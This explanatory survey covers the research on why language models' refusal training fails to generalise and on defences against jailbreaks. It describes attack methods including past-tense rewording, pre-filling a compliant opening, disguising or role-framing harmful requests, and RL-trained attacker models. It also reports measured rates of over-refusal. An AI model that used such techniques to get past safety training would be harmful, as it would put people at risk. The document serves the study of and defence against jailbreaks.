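Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that leading models often answered harmful requests they would otherwise refuse when the requests were reworded in the past tense. Most of those models were trained with RLHF as well as SFT, so this failure wasn't limited to SFT.

They then tried to close it in GPT-3.5 Turbo with more demonstrations. They took 50 harmful requests, made 394 reworded versions and paired each with a refusal. To limit over-refusal, they mixed in different amounts of ordinary conversation. They tested the result on 50 other harmful requests, with 20 attempts at each, and on 100 harmless requests about similar topics:

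| Refusals as a share of the new training data | Harmful requests that got through | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No new training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The repair carried over to requests that weren't in the training data. The training data had to include examples of the new wording, but it didn't have to pair that wording with every harmful aim. Complete protection, however, came with a good deal of over-refusal.

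Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite evidence that refusals taught in English extend to other languages without such repair. They suggest that a model internally represents a request and its translation similarly, but represents the reworded request differently. If so, developers can't tell from the list alone which new requests the model will refuse, because that depends on which requests the model treats as similar to the listed ones.

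The experiments also show why 63% is only a rough guide. Success rates often levelled off after about ten attempts, well below 100% for some models, so the attempts can't have been independent.

The models in these tests are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often this rewording would work today. Once researchers publish a weakness, developers can add examples of it to the training data and retest new models on it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra and earlier jailbreaks. This helps against known wordings but may not help against unknown ones, so some training methods target jailbreaks nobody has seen yet.

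Coverage in more recent models is still uneven. In *aiXamine* (2026), which evaluates released models from the outside, Grok 3 scored above 90 in two categories of a safety test and below 70 in three others. Grok 3's successor closed part of the gap. The paper compares current alignment methods to overfitting because they raise refusals in targeted situations but don't extend far beyond the training data. That reading is plausible, but it can't be confirmed without knowing what each model was trained on.

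### The first few words

Refusal training can also fail to carry over from the start of an answer to the rest of it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

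They then took the pretrained versions of both models, which had no safety training, and started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Pretraining text contains many apologies, so a pretrained model can predict how they usually continue. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its measured effect by changing only the opening words.

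The researchers compared the probabilities that the chat and pretrained models gave to each token of a harmful answer. The probabilities differed far more on the first few tokens than on later ones.

This is possible because an answer's probability is a product. If a harmful answer $h$ begins with the token $h_1$ and continues with $h_{>1}$, then

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

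Say the two factors start at 0.5 and 0.8, which makes the whole answer 40% likely. If training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second alone, the answer's probability falls to 0.08%. The model looks very safe in tests, but after that first token it is still 80% likely to continue with the rest of the answer.

The SFT loss doesn't prevent this. A refusal demonstration contributes one term for each token of the refusal, and each term depends on the refusal's own earlier words. From the bookshop's data, the model learns what follows "I'd rather not". People who write demonstrations don't start to reveal the ending and then refuse, so no demonstration contains a reply that begins "The murderer is", and the loss has no term for what should come next.

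RLHF leaves the same gap for a different reason. Once a model nearly always opens with a refusal, its rollouts contain hardly any harmful openings for the reward model to penalise.

Qi and colleagues filled the gap with demonstrations in which a reply starts out harmful and then switches to a refusal. The loss covered only the refusal, so the model didn't learn to write the harmful part. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these examples, mixed with ordinary instructions. Safety training now affected its token probabilities much further into a harmful answer, and the model resisted all three kinds of attack in their tests better than before. Its win rate on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Since the remedy was itself SFT, shallow refusals seem to come from a gap in the usual demonstrations and not to be an unavoidable result of the loss.

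Shallow refusals may also help explain why ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety. After SFT on summaries of conversations, the Llama model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When the researchers penalised changes to the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. Gemma's rate stayed at about 2% with or without the penalty, so the problem isn't universal.

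The opening words of a reply remain a useful measure in newer models. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) adds up the probabilities that a reply starts with each of 22 refusal phrases, for five models. Fine-tuning on harmful examples cut the total from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. A defence applied during training brought it back to 0.34–0.77.

### Less safe after mathematics

Harmless training data can weaken a model's caution by another route. Ren and colleagues, whose long maths solutions improved their models' science and programming, also tested those models on harmful requests. They compared two versions of the same training data. Both had the same problems and final solutions, but only one included the long reasoning that came before each solution. These are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base:

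| Training | Complied with harmful requests | Answers with self-rationalisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| Maths, final solutions only | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| Maths, with long reasoning | 53.7% | 67.3% |

The data contained nothing harmful and the two versions had the same mathematical content, so the long reasoning accounts for most of the damage. Before training, the model often gave a short refusal. Afterwards, it tended to start with a warning, conclude that an answer would serve a legitimate purpose such as education, and then provide it. The third column counts these responses.

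Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to persist with problems and look for ways around obstacles, and now treated its own reluctance as another obstacle. If they are right, the same habit made the model less safe and better at science and programming. At successive points in the training with long reasoning, self-rationalisation and compliance rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.98.

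The evidence for this explanation is weaker than that figure suggests. The researchers detected self-rationalisation by searching for set patterns, which longer answers are more likely to contain. Training on the final solutions alone made self-rationalisation five times as common, but compliance rose by only 3.3 points. The researchers also counted only answers with the highest harmfulness score, so a model that had only become more thorough could look less safe.

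These were pretrained models without refusal training, so the experiment measured how much they lost of whatever caution they had picked up in pretraining. A model with refusal training might lose less or more. Qi and colleagues' Llama chat model went from 1.5% to only 3.3% after SFT on school maths problems, but those had short solutions, which also did little harm in Ren and colleagues' experiment.

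A safe-sounding opening also seems to be a weaker guarantee of a safe answer in a model that reasons at length, because the model generates thousands more tokens in which it can become unsafe. *First Token Matters* (2026) tracks an internal refusal signal in such models and associates unsafe answers with a drop in that signal around the first generated token. But one of the models showed a similar drop on harmless requests, so the drop alone doesn't indicate an unsafe answer.

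### Can finite safety data ever be enough?

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) argue that no hand-written set of safe answers can rule out jailbreaks. They divide a prompt into a concept, which is what the user wants to know about, and a query, which is how the user asks. An attacker can change the query but not the concept. In the bookshop example, the murderer's identity is the concept and the editor's story is part of the query.

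For a harmful concept, the model has $n$ possible answers, of which $H$ are harmful. Su and colleagues assume that safety training makes the harmful answers less likely without removing them. They call a prompt a jailbreak if the harmful answers' total probability reaches a threshold $p$. The threshold should be low, because an attacker who can ask 100 times can expect about one harmful answer even if the probability is only 1% each time.

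They also assume that a new query can move the model's probabilities by a distance of up to $\varepsilon$. The theorem says that the attacker then succeeds with a probability of at least

$$1 - \gamma_s\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(a + \varepsilon\sqrt{n-1}\right)\right), \qquad a \approx \frac{H - 1 - (n-1)p}{\sqrt{(n-1)\,p\,(1-p)}}.$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The factor $\gamma_s$ measures how strongly training concentrates models in the safest region, compared with spreading them evenly over every possible set of probabilities.

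With 1,001 possible answers, a threshold of 10%, $\gamma_s = 1$ and an attacker who can't change the probabilities, the bound is about 98% if 121 of the answers are harmful and about 2% if 81 are. The bound rises sharply when the harmful share of the answers is close to the threshold. If a new query can change the probabilities by 0.1, the bound with 81 harmful answers rises from about 2% to about 85%.

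Su and colleagues conclude that the balance between harmful and safe answers determines whether refusals extend to new requests. Pretraining text contains harmful material in countless wordings, but people can write only a limited number of safe replies, so the harmful answers will always outnumber the safe ones.

The bound weakens as $\gamma_s$ grows. In the example with 121 harmful answers, raising $\gamma_s$ to 10 lowers the bound to about 82%, and raising it to 100 makes the bound negative, which gives the attacker no guarantee. Safety training is meant to concentrate probability in this way. A model with a million possible harmful answers may still give them a total probability of one in a billion, because a single refusal can take nearly all the probability. The proof therefore shows that jailbreaks are unavoidable only for models whose probabilities training hasn't concentrated enough,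 although the theorem's title omits this condition.

The theorem also doesn't determine how large $\varepsilon$ is for a real model. That depends on how well refusals carry over from one way of asking to another, so it has to be measured. Translating a request seems to change a refusal-trained model's probabilities only a little, while the 2024 rewording changed them a lot.

Su and colleagues acknowledge that whether a concept is harmful can depend on culture, law and circumstances, which their model leaves out. In the bookshop example, writing the confession is the right response if the customer really is the book's editor, so the assistant has to judge the customer's story as well as the request.

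## Do other training methods prevent jailbreaks?

RLHF trains a model on judgements of its own answers, but models trained with it were still open to jailbreaks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion jailbroke models by rewording requests, and most of those models had been trained with RLHF. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) tested three chat models that their developers had trained for safety. When asked directly, none gave a harmful answer to any of 100 harmful requests. An automated attack that rewrote the requests to look harmless succeeded for 88% of them with Llama-3.1-8B, 98% with GPT-4.1 mini and 99% with Qwen-2.5-7B.

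RL doesn't remove the coverage problem because it changes where the answers come from and leaves the prompts as they were. It tries to maximise the average score

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\right].$$

RL samples new answers $y$ from the model throughout training, so it can penalise mistakes that nobody wrote down. But the prompts $x$ come from a finite collection $D$, just as in SFT. If no customer in $D$ claims to be the book's editor, the bookshop's assistant never writes the confession letter during training, so the letter never gets a low score.

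Adding the editor's request to $D$ might not be enough, because the reward model also has limited coverage, having been fitted to people's comparisons on another finite set of prompts. If those people often preferred letters that stayed in character, and never saw one that gave away an ending, the reward model may give the confession a high score. RL would then make the spoiler more likely.

### Reinforcement learning and SFT compared

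RL might still carry over to new requests better than SFT. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared the two on reasoning models, using the prompts from STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 safety examples. For SFT, each model learned to reproduce the dataset's reasoning and answers, which DeepSeek-R1 had generated. For RL, each model wrote its own reasoning and answer, and a general-purpose reward model scored them together.

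The researchers also ran SFT on SafeChain, another safety dataset. Both safety scores below run from 0 to 1, and the last two columns are percentages:

| Model and training | Safety (AttaQ) | Safety (AIR-Bench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Maths (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.5 | 42.6 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
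| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 74.2 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 57.0 | 67.6 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 74.7 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 75.2 |

RL had the best safety scores on both models, but it beat SFT on the same prompts by only 0.02 to 0.07. The choice of SFT dataset changed the scores by 0.22 to 0.39. The model mattered too, since SFT on STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score of Granite 4.0 Tiny, an IBM model with a different architecture, by only 0.02.

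Jia and colleagues conclude that SFT often damages reasoning. That conclusion fits the weaker datasets better than it fits STAR-1, which slightly raised both models' maths scores. RL also benefited from information that SFT lacked, because its reward model drew on a large collection of earlier preferences.

The experiment doesn't show which method resists jailbreaks better because Jia and colleagues didn't test targeted attacks. They also didn't measure over-refusal, which matters because AIR-Bench only counts refusals.

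Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of a model's ordinary RL data with realistic conversations about subjects such as health, law and engineering. They scored the answers for traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one that had the same amount of ordinary RL on 44 of 53 outside evaluations, and significantly worse on three.

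They then told both models to play a character who gives bad medical advice. On five health tests, the ordinary model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the other model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. As a control, the researchers used the same conversations but scored the answers for general helpfulness, and none of ten evaluations improved significantly. So the gains came from what the scoring rewarded, not from the new prompts alone. The study didn't include an SFT version, and instructions to play a harmful character are only one kind of attack.

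### Reasoning about a written policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) blames some jailbreaks on the way models learn their rules. In RLHF, a written policy guides whoever labels the answers, but the model sees only the labels and has to work out the rule from them. Deliberative alignment trains the model on the content of the policy, in these steps:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
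2. They give it safety-related prompts together with the relevant part of the policy, and record its reasoning and answers.
3. A reward model that can read the policy filters out poor responses.
4. Developers remove the policy from the prompts and run SFT on the remaining reasoning and answers.
5. They run RL, with scores from the same reward model.

Step 4 trains the model to recall the policy by itself. The demonstrations contain an argument as well as an answer, much as in Anthropic's work on teaching Claude reasons. In one example, a user disguised a request with a simple code. OpenAI's o1 decoded it, reasoned that the user wanted help hiding from the police, and refused.

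OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests that sound harmful. This is a strong result because most methods improve one of these and worsen the other. But o1 also differed from those models in general reasoning ability, so the comparison can't show how much the policy contributed.

A later study found that the method leaves a good deal of unsafe behaviour in small models. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used larger reasoning models to write the training data for models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt. For many of the prompts where a single sample was unsafe, more than half of the eight answers were safe. This is a problem for developers whose users can retry, because a prompt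 that usually gets a safe answer will sometimes get an unsafe one.

Pathmanathan and Huang think the unsafe answers are left over from before the model's safety training. They compared the internal representations of each answer in the original and trained models, and found that these representations were more alike for unsafe answers. Choosing whichever of eight answers had the least similar representations cut attacks' success rate by 28% to 35% on average across three tests. After a further stage of RL, the same selection still cut it by 22% to 48%, so RL hadn't removed the problem. Before RL, the selection also lowered scores by about 8% in maths and 11% in general knowledge.

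Their explanation is plausible but hard to confirm by comparing answers with the original model's. Safety training teaches a new style of refusing, so safe answers would look less like the original model's even if the unsafe answers had some other cause.

The choice of teacher greatly affected the student's general ability. The 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its score on general tests after learning from the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. Larger teachers did less damage, but they didn't always produce safer students.

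Yeo and colleagues tried a much simpler kind of reasoning, in which the model states what the user wants before it answers. They took 100 harmful requests in disguise and showed a teacher model both the disguised and the plain versions. The teacher wrote down the intent behind each request, followed by a safe answer. The researchers added five times as many harmless requests in the same format (ten times as many for GPT-4.1 mini) and ran SFT on the whole set. These are the success rates of the attack that rewrites requests:

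| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| More SFT on refusals of plain requests | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| Prompting the model to analyse intent | 32% | 89% | 60% |
| SFT on stating the intent first | 19% | 22% | 40% |

The last two rows show that training worked better than prompting. Comparing the last row with the second is less informative, because only the intent data contained disguised requests, which may account for some of the difference. Yeo and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the answer scores 10 out of 10 for harmfulness, and GPT-4.1 mini's answers still averaged 6.5 after the new training.

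The new training caused less over-refusal than the other defences. It is SFT and uses the same loss as the training on refusals that did almost nothing to stop this attack.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

In 2025 OpenAI changed what its safety training rewards. It had trained o3 to either comply or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how this can fail with two requests for the same technical information about setting off fireworks. o3 fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise but refused the blunter one.

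Their alternative, safe completion, judges the answer. It starts with an SFT stage like that of deliberative alignment, but the model learns three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without the dangerous details, and a refusal that suggests something else. In the RL stage, one reward model scores each answer's helpfulness $h$ from 0 to 1, and another scores its safety $s$ from 0 to 1. The reward is

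$$r = h \times s.$$

With invented scores, three replies to the bookshop's "editor" might come out like this:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full confession letter | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| A letter in the same voice that doesn't identify the murderer | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

A reward for refusing would give the flat refusal the full score and the third reply zero. The product gives the third reply the highest reward, and the assistant doesn't need to find out whether the customer is an editor. An answer with a minor slip can also score between 0 and 1 for safety, so the model learns how bad an answer is as well as whether it breaks a rule, which it can't learn from a single reference answer.

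Judging answers also makes disguises less useful. The customer can change the story around the request, but a letter that names the murderer contains the same spoiler whatever the story. This helps the reward model more than the finished assistant, because the reward model scores answers only during training, and the assistant then has to handle new requests without it.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear, slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity, and about as safe otherwise. Its safe replies to malicious requests also scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

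Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, judged 90% of this version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found this version's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version's in 30%, with the rest tied.

The remaining failures were also less serious. On biology prompts that could lead to dangerous information, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5, which had safe-completion training. GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, so the training may account for only part of the difference. The prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT use, where few people try as hard to jailbreak the model as a determined attacker would.

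### The same answer under different framing

Consistency training deals with disguises more directly. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, looked for harmful requests that a model refused when they were plain but answered when they came with misleading framing, such as a role for the model to play. They used the model's own refusal of the plain request as the reference answer for the framed one:

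$$L = -\log \pi(y_{\text{plain}} \mid x_{\text{framed}}).$$

This is ordinary SFT on an unusual choice of data. In Su and colleagues' terms, it is meant to reduce $\varepsilon$, which is how far a new way of asking can move the model's probabilities. The researchers collected between 830 and 1,330 examples for each model and trained on them once.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of successful attacks on one test fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also answered noticeably fewer harmless requests that sound harmful. Across two attack tests and two tests of harmless requests, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and the model answered 75.5% of the harmless requests. A second version, which trained the model's internal activations to match instead of its output, left the model answering 88.3% of the harmless requests, but attacks succeeded 38.1% of the time. The researchers expect that adding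 harmless requests to the training data would reduce over-refusal, but they hadn't done so.

They also tried DPO, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the model's harmful answer to the framed request as the rejected one. This adds the negative feedback that SFT lacks. DPO often reduced successful attacks at least as much as consistency training did, but it made the models refuse harmless requests more often.

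Training on an older model's answers worked about as well as training on the model's own. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the older model's answers led to less over-refusal on one test. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from including framed requests in the data, regardless of which model wrote the refusals.

The method assumes that the framing is irrelevant, but the framing matters if the customer really is the book's editor. A model that learns to ignore who is asking and why will get such cases wrong, which may partly cause the over-refusal. The method also needs a model that already handles the plain request well, since otherwise the model would learn to be consistently unsafe.

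Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, replaced the fixed refusals with feedback on the model's current answers. They keep a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. The student sees the framed request $x_{\text{framed}}$ and writes an answer. The teacher sees the plain request $x_{\text{plain}}$ and computes how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. For the token $y_t$, the difference is

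$$\delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x_{\text{framed}}, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x_{\text{plain}}, y_{<t}).$$

Suppose the student starts the confession with "Dear", which it gave a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives 0.02. The difference in log probability is about 3.4, so training makes the word less likely. If the student starts with "I'd" at 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the difference is about −1.1, so training makes it more likely. The student gets feedback on every token it writes, including the bad ones, and nobody has to label anything.

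### Known attacks and new ones

Han and colleagues trained three open models on 100 disguised harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. Before training, attacks using a fixed set of disguises succeeded against 32% to 38% of requests. After training, the rates were 0%, 0% and 1% with the on-policy method and 0%, 4% and 0% with SFT, so the two methods looked equally good.

The researchers then used RL to train a separate attacker model against each defended model, rewarding it for getting harmful answers. The attacker succeeded on about 97% of requests against models without the extra training. Against the two Qwen models, it succeeded on 12% and 4% of requests after SFT, and on 0% and 1% after the on-policy method.

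The fixed set made the original models look far safer than they were and hid the difference between the two kinds of training. A fixed set tests a model on disguises that the set's creators knew about, and developers may have trained on similar ones. An attacker that adapts is also a limited test. This one was a 7-billion-parameter model with a fixed amount of training, and a stronger attacker might have found more jailbreaks.

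The paper also reports the SFT results inconsistently. The attack success rate averages 5% in the detailed results, but the abstract implies 13% and the introduction gives 87%. The figures for individual models agree with the 5% average.

The on-policy method's clearer advantage was that models kept more of their other abilities. After SFT against jailbreaks, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, scored below 10% on tests of science, maths and following instructions. The on-policy version kept much of its ability and refused far fewer harmless requests. This fits the earlier evidence that training on a model's own answers disturbs its other abilities less. Han and colleagues didn't compare their method with RLHF or DPO, so it may not be the best way to use such feedback.

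### Training a character

*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used SFT to teach a model an honest and considerate character. The idea was that a model with this character would refuse harmful requests without having seen each type. A larger model first wrote a description of a kind, honest and capable person, then answered about 600 questions from personality tests and a survey of social values as that person would. It also turned the questions into everyday situations, such as an invitation from a new neighbour, and answered those the same way.

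They added 240 refusals of harmful requests, also written in character, and ran SFT on all of this without the description. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same harmful requests with ordinary refusals, plus enough ordinary conversation to match the total length. The second column below averages five safety tests. For the third, the researchers started each reply with a few compliant words:

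| Model and training | Harmful answers | Harmful answers after a compliant opening | Harmless requests answered in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, ordinary refusals | 7.7% | 65.1% | 24.4% |
| Gemma2-2B, safe character | 1.8% | 23.3% | 42.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, ordinary refusals | 15.3% | 42.6% | 30.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, safe character | 8.7% | 16.5% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, ordinary refusals | 0.9% | 6.7% | 56.8% |
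| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, safe character | 3.5% | 1.9% | 66.4% |

The Gemma and Llama models were pretrained but had no earlier safety training. Training on the character data made them both safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Their refusals also depended less on the opening words of the response, a dependence that Qi and colleagues had identified as a weakness of ordinary safety training. Each model's average score on nine general tests was within half a point of its average after ordinary SFT, although some individual scores differed by more.

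The averages include plain harmful requests, which are easier to refuse. On the two jailbreak tests alone, attacks on the Llama model still succeeded 27% and 14% of the time. Even with the character, the model fully answered only about half of the harmless questions, which were chosen because they sound harmful.

The method did much less for models that were already aligned. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, training on ordinary refusals stopped more attacks than training on the character. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the rate of harmful answers after a compliant opening rose from 22.5% to 28.6% with character training but fell to 17.2% with ordinary refusals. Pang and colleagues suggest that an aligned model already has a character of sorts, which the new training has to overwrite. Nearly every assistant in public use has had safety training, so the method has less to offer them.

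It is also hard to tell how much the character itself contributed, because the refusals written in character also give fuller reasons than the ordinary ones. They tend to appeal to empathy, fairness or respect for others.

Pang and colleagues report that their method also beat RLHF, but that comparison shows very little. Their RLHF training used 1% of an RLHF dataset, took less than four minutes on four processors, and did not make the model safer.

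### Jailbreaks in late 2026

Newer models resist jailbreaks better. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In Astra's system card, a safety report, OpenAI describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks, including in longer interactions. OpenAI bases this on fixed tests and on having people inside and outside the company try to break the model, then repairing the weaknesses they found.

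OpenAI credits new training techniques but doesn't describe them, so it's unclear whether SFT, RL or better data caused the improvement. The remaining 8.5% is the success rate of attacks OpenAI chose, and someone who can invent new ones or keep trying may succeed more often. Besides training the model, OpenAI runs separate classifiers that look for misuse while people use it.
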